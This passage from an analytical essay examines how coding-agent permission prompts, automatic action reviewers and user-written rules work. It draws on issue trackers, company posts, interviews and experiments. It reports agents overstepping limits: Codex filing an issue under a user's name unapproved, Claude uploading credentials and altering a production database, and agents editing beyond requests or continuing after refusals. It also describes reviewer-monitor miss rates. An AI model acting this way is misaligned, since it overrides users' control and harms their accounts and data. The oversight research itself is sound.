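That gap is large, but it rests on 34 AI-generated reproducers, of which maintainers rejected 8. With a sample this small, the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 41%. The sample includes only reproducers that were openly AI-generated, which maintainers may judge more harshly. Maintainers used 13 of the 34, a slightly higher share than for other reproducers, though chance could explain that difference.

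The results may not apply to coding agents. Liu, Lyu and colleagues excluded projects with more than 4,000 issues in the period, which rules out Claude Code and Gemini CLI. People who report problems with a coding agent already have a tool that can write the report for them, so the share of AI-written reports in those trackers could well be higher.

AI help with writing issues could bring in some of the people missing from the trackers, such as users who don't write English well or don't know which logs to attach. But a model may add a preference the user never expressed. If it turns "it deleted my notes" into a request for "granular, auditable permissions", a researcher coding the issue will record a wish for user control that came from the model.

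Project rules may also lead people to hide their use of AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions. For issues, bug reports and security reports, 14.6% forbid AI, about 17% permit or encourage it, and the rest give no guidance. Where AI is forbidden, someone who needs it to translate a complaint can use it without saying so or not complain at all.

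Sometimes no person decided to file the report. In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, a developer describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a firmware problem, with access to GitHub's command-line program. By morning, Codex had filed an issue with the makers of Wokwi, the emulator it was using, under the developer's name and without approval. The issue was well organised and included logs. Codex's role became known only because a maintainer asked a follow-up question.

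This failure of user control appeared publicly as a firmware bug report in another project's tracker. A search for approval problems in the Codex tracker would miss it, and a study of Wokwi would count it as a person's complaint.

### New limits on who may post

In 2026, projects also began to restrict who could contribute, mostly because AI had made low-quality submissions so easy to produce. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) dates the change at Codex to 27 January, when OpenAI stopped taking pull requests it hadn't invited. By September, OpenAI no longer accepted any code from outsiders, according to its guide, though it still welcomed issues. OpenAI explains that outside pull requests often concern low-priority problems or affect few users, and that reviewing them can take longer than writing the fix.

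Some outsiders responded by filing their proposals as issues, with working code in their own copies of the project. Outside pull requests about Codex's approval prompts would therefore have declined after January, and issues about them might have increased, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

GitHub built similar limits into its site. In June, it began letting projects cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). The maintainers of AutoGPT, an agent framework, use such a cap, and one told GitHub that it had made them want to review pull requests again. Later that month, GitHub added a setting that lets only people with write access open issues (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). In August, it extended that permission to trusted helpers who sort issues (GitHub, *Triage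 role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026).

Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) notes that the limit on who can open issues is off by default, and that it may shut out people whose first useful contribution would have been a bug report. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, worries about this limit more than the others because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report a problem. Chiang also notes that since late October projects can exempt people from the pull request cap if they have an older account or enough merged work. Such rules favour regular contributors, who probably know the defaults and how to change them. A drop in reports after a project adopts these limits therefore doesn't show that users are satisfied.

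Some private channels for reporting vulnerabilities have narrowed too. According to Liu, Lyu and colleagues, the file-transfer project curl ended its payments for vulnerability reports in January, and HackerOne and Google suspended some of their own reporting channels. Finders who lose a private channel may post in public or give up, so the number of public security issues can change because of changes in private channels as well as changes on the public trackers.

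### Checks to apply to a conclusion

A second source helps most when its filters differ from the tracker's. Forums attract some people who don't use GitHub, and advisories cover flaws that finders reported privately. The overlap between two sources gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose a tracker has 60 deletions, a forum has 40, and 12 appear in both. Since 12 of the forum's 40 are also in the tracker, the overlap suggests that the tracker catches about 30% of deletions, so the total would be about 60 / 0.3 = 200. This estimate is usually too low, because people who post in one place are more likely to post in the other, and because it leaves out harms that nobody noticed. The method also requires a record of duplicates, which most researchers throw away.

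Researchers should compare two projects over the same fixed period and note when each changed its reporting rules or defaults, so that a change in the rules doesn't look like a change in opinion. For example, comparing Codex pull requests from autumn 2025 with those from spring 2026 mostly measures the effect of OpenAI's new policy.

Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single figure. "Leaks make up 17% of file harms" becomes "between 9% and 67%, if people report leaks at anywhere from twice to a tenth of the rate for other harms". That range is wide, but readers who disagree with the assumption can change it. The number of different kinds of failure is better given as a minimum. Yan read 90 of the 608 most promising issues in three batches and still found five new technical types of failure in the last batch, so there were probably more to find even among the public threads.

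A search for threads that contradict a conclusion should use different words from the search that led to it. Someone who has concluded that approval prompts are useless should look for users who refused a dangerous command, were glad the agent had asked, or complained when an update removed a prompt. Someone who has concluded that users want more prompts should look for people who turned them off and stayed happy. These users have little reason to open an issue, so they are more likely to turn up in replies to other people's threads.

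## Comparing the tracker with lab documentation and interviews

Lab documentation and interviews can fill some of the gaps in a tracker. A company can count every prompt its product shows, including those nobody complains about, and an interviewer can question people who would never file an issue. But both sources have their own limitations, because companies choose which numbers to publish and people tend to describe their own habits favorably.

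The simplest way to compare the sources is to answer the same five questions from each. The companies' answers below come mainly from two posts about automatic review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in Codex at OpenAI, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of Claude Code's version. Anthropic's permissions manual also states what each kind of rule should do.

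The interviews come from *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) spoke to 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether others recognised the same patterns. Eight hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about it.

| Question | Trackers and forums | Company documents | Interviews and survey |
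|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent interrupt? | Single bad cases, such as 23 approvals for one question | OpenAI staff: 720 of 10,000 actions under manual approval, 3 with automatic review | No count, but one person complains of a click "every 10 seconds" |
| Why do people switch safeguards off? | Approvals that don't last, prompts that hide the command, no middle setting | Fatigue and lost time | Familiarity, deadlines, trust in a sandbox |
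| What does a safeguard promise? | What users took a label such as "full access" to mean | The intended behaviour and some of its limits | What users expect a refusal to cover |
| Which alternatives did the project refuse? | Outsiders' proposals, sometimes with a reason | A few designs that the company tested and dropped | Not covered, since the participants spoke as users |
| Who objected? | Named accounts, in their own words, with dates | Nobody by name | Numbered participants, with quotations |

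All three sources support the view that many people approve requests without reading them and that prompts slow work down. They conflict on how many people do this, and on whether people switch safeguards off more because of fatigue or because of faulty permissions.

### How often the agent interrupts

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 had to cross the sandbox boundary, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

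That is 240 times fewer interruptions, which OpenAI rounds to about 200. Interruptions fell because a model made the decisions that users would otherwise have made. The agent did not become 240 times more restrained, since 713 actions still left the sandbox.

OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox's settings, and its staff aren't typical users. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes company rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and can block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them. If those rules applied when OpenAI took its snapshot, users without them would probably see more than 720 prompts in 10,000 actions.

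At OpenAI's manual rate, a session of 300 actions would produce about 22 prompts. In *Codex VSCode Extension*, a user reported approving 23 commands so that Codex could read some files and answer a simple question. The extension apparently read files through the terminal, so each read required a command. OpenAI's average would not have shown this problem, and the user's post doesn't show how common it was.

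### What an approval rate shows

Only the companies know how often users approve an agent's requests. Anthropic gave the rate for Claude Code as 93% in its engineering post and 97% in August, and argued that many users must be approving by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because if 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user should approve about 99% of them. Fatigue from repeated dialogs can't explain why OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is a model, approved 99% of the requests it saw.

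Anthropic has better evidence in its August post, where it reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People can dislike a plan for many reasons, so the gap doesn't measure attention exactly, but it shows that the same users push back when they care about the answer.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports the same conclusion. Testers refused the planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would cause such a drop, although testers with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed.

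Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

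The survey results are more flattering. Among the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, a figure that Salerno and colleagues think is probably too low.

The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. In total, 75 people (70.1%) said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 claimed close attention without claiming careful reading.

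The survey respondents may be skimming routine requests and reading the risky ones, which would be sensible. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. But when Anthropic planted the kind of request that should stand out, most of its testers approved it. Those testers were different people with nothing of their own at stake, so the result doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about themselves, but it is a good reason not to treat 47.7% as a measure of how many users would catch a dangerous command.

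### Why people switch safeguards off

Anthropic's August post also contains figures on users' settings that no outsider could collect. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This second figure combines a very risky choice with an ordinary one, since "don't ask again" may cover only the command that runs a project's tests.

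As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because the agent can write and run any program in that language. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically everything, while in the second, about a quarter of active users did so.

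OpenAI found the same habit among its staff, where a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings let Codex start another copy of itself in YOLO mode without asking. They work at an AI company, so they probably knew what an agent could do.

Both companies blame the interruptions. The issue reports also describe approval fatigue, but in many of them the user had first tried a narrower setting that didn't work. In *Any horizon for the always run/always accept bug fix?*, a user of Google's Antigravity complained that they still got prompts with "always run" selected. The user had installed extensions that accepted the prompts automatically, but these tended to break when Antigravity updated. The user wanted one button to override everything, with finer choices later.

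This case also casts some doubt on the companies' approval totals, because a product's logs might well record an extension's clicks as a person approving every request. Nobody has published how many approvals come from such tools, and the number may be small. But the thread shows a cause of high approval rates that the company would have trouble detecting in its own data.

A company launching automatic review has a reason to emphasise fatigue, which automatic review solves, over a broken "always allow" button. Users who post in a tracker have a reason to emphasise the button, because they want someone to fix it. Both explanations are probably right for some users, and the available figures don't show which applies to more people.

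Interview participants gave reasons for paying less attention to the agent that rarely appear in the tracker or the lab documentation. One (P08) described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing before testing the result. Another (P03) worried about permissions at first but found the requests all similar and "stopped caring". Some paid less attention because the agent was working in a controlled environment, which is reasonable if that environment does limit the damage.

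People who stop reading prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result when it has finished, and 50.5% set limits beforehand, while 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. These answers overlap too. A tracker shows almost none of this supervision, because people rarely file an issue to report that they checked the changes afterwards. A researcher who sees YOLO mode in a bug report therefore can't assume that the user had given up control of the work.

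### What a safeguard promises

Manuals are the best evidence of what a company intends a safeguard to do, but issue threads are better evidence of what users thought they had been offered. For example, Yurukusa describes issue 6527, a complaint about an ignored ask rule. A researcher who hadn't read the manual might take the complaint for a feature request, but from the manual alone they would assume that the rule worked.

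Some promises in lab documentation depend on another party. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before a destructive call to a connected app if the tool's description labels it as destructive. A user who remembers only the word "always" will expect the same protection from tools without that label.

Manuals can also record past faults. Claude Code lets users type a comment when they answer a permission prompt. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field on a file prompt approved that action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user typing a reason for refusing could have approved the action by accident. Anthropic's manual includes the version number but not how many people this affected.

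Testing a product can uncover failures that neither its manual nor its users mention. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting ensured that it would ask every time. In Cowork, the researchers found no way inside the app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session.

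An unsent draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have intended the behaviour. But a user who never sees a prompt has little reason to report that one was missing, so this kind of failure will seldom appear in trackers.

Even a refusal can be ambiguous. One interviewed practitioner (P12) refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. P12 couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. In Claude Code, answering "No" with a comment lets Claude continue, while answering "No" without one usually stops the turn. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to reject a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

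Permission can also be wider than the request. Another participant (P06) gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The harness had worked as promised, since the agent stayed inside the workspace, even though the agent went beyond the user's request.

### Refused alternatives and the people who objected

Anthropic reports trying several designs for the model that reviews actions in auto mode. When the reviewer could read the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, it was worse at catching overeager actions, meaning dangerous steps the agent takes in an effort to help. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on showing the reviewer the tool calls and the user's messages.

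This is a clear account of a choice between safety and autonomy and the company's reasons for it, and nobody could have reconstructed it from Claude Code's tracker. But it covers variations on one design. Anthropic argues only briefly against relying on the sandbox, which it had earlier promoted as a way to reduce prompts but here calls "high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability. The account also omits users' proposals, such as approvals that expire.

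The public threads contain those proposals and sometimes a maintainer's reason for declining them. In the dispute over deny rules, for example, the thread includes the user's reply to Anthropic's refusal, and the manual later described different behaviour. Company posts rarely include such exchanges.

Users sometimes request features that may already exist. In *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, a user wanted some control over how Codex approves actions, "maybe even some instructions somewhere". According to OpenAI's manual, users can replace the reviewer's policy with their own. OpenAI may have added this option after the post, or the user may not have known about it. A researcher should check the manual from the date of the post before counting it as demand for a missing feature.

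The survey gives a rough idea of demand among people who don't post. The most popular request was a lasting record of what the agent did, at 57.9%, followed by finer control over permissions or resources, at 56.1%. Requests for finer control are also common in the issue threads, but requests for a record are much harder to find, perhaps because a missing log seldom stops anyone's work.

### Is the tracker more candid?

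Users in public threads are often blunt, while company posts report such users as percentages. In *How many times do we need to see the correction*, a Cursor user called a change in approvals "a ridiculous regression". When staff asked for a version number and a screenshot, the user replied, "Please don't treat me like this is a unique issue."

The maintainers in these threads are less candid because they know that customers and journalists may read their replies. The Cursor employee then explained that terminal commands need approval by default "for safety". That may have been accurate, but the user had asked why commands that used to need one approval now needed two. The employee gave a reason for having prompts but didn't say whether Cursor had made the change on purpose.

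Some company documents contain admissions that would be surprising in a support thread. Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer on 52 real overeager actions and found that it missed 17% of them. The company called this "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It also described incidents from an internal log that outsiders would not have seen, including one in which Claude uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials to an internal computing cluster and another in which it tried to alter the structure of a production database.

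The 17% figure rests on about 9 missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic built the test from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Reporting bias can therefore affect a company's internal data as well as a public tracker.

These admissions also did Anthropic little harm, because high approval rates make manual prompts look bad and Anthropic published them alongside a product meant to replace those prompts. In August, when it announced auto mode as the default, it stated that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. That post includes the advice to review high-stakes production changes in person but omits the 17% figure. The two posts don't strictly contradict each other, because the August comparison was with typical users and the earlier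 warning was about careful ones, but someone who read only the August post would come away more confident in auto mode.

Whether a statement serves the speaker's interests is a better guide to its reliability than where it appeared. Anthropic's 17% figure and the OpenAI staff's careless rules deserve more trust than most company claims because neither makes the company look good. An interviewee who admits to approving without reading also deserves more trust. A user who claims to understand every risk in a post demanding fewer prompts deserves less trust.

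### Would finer control protect people better?

Many users in the threads and more than half of the survey respondents want narrower permissions. Two reviews of permission systems also find the current choices poor. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems, mostly from academic papers, and looked for three qualities: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three. The commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

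*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems using public documentation up to April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, and 14 support written policies. These numbers describe the features products offer, so a product counts as having approval prompts even if a quarter of its sessions run without them.

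Wang and colleagues also state that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe, and that none checks actions against the user's request. Both claims are hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic had released as a preview in March. Its reviewer compares actions with the user's messages and decides most doubtful cases alone. Wang and colleagues could reasonably reply that people still write the rules it works under, and that Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated refusals. But they cite industry practice as evidence that human judgment is more reliable, and within months that practice moved toward relying on models' judgment.

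The reviews also conflict on whether people can take permissions back. Michael and Roesner report that most commercial agents let users change permissions later, but that only six of the 21 proposals clearly do. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let users narrow an agent's access at all. Anthropic's manual describes a dialog where users can remove a rule while Claude is working, so Wang and colleagues' count looks too low today. They may still be right that people rarely use such controls.

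An experiment suggests that letting users write rules is not enough. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

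One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | People | Average prompts | Excessive actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
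|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model reviewed first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excess than those who approved each action. They also differed from the group with the model by 14.5 points, but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

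The rules themselves let few excessive actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead did so because the user approved them when asked. If these users had approved at the first group's 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the excessive actions, slightly more than that group did.

Yan can't explain why people with their own rules approved so much more often. Part of the difference, but only part, is that some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. Of the 31 people with their own rules who were asked about the lounge pass, 19 approved it. Even if the four who weren't asked had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people asked to approve each action.

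The experiment involved no real money or data, and Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that wrote rules. The result was similar in the original random sample, though only 16 people in it had written rules. The four categories were also much broader than the permissions users request in the threads, so the study doesn't show that a narrow rule for one command would fail. Plain-language categories also need a model to sort tools into them, and Yan's version missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

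In Yan's study, people without a software background refused about 60% of the excessive actions when they had to decide on each one. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, while the testers read shell commands, often in much longer sessions. Both differences could matter, but the studies didn't separate their effects.

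Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who blocked the least. Satisfied comments about a permission feature are therefore weak evidence that it protects anyone. Similarly, an issue requesting an "ask" rule shows that someone wants to decide case by case, but the rule adds safety only if that person sometimes refuses.
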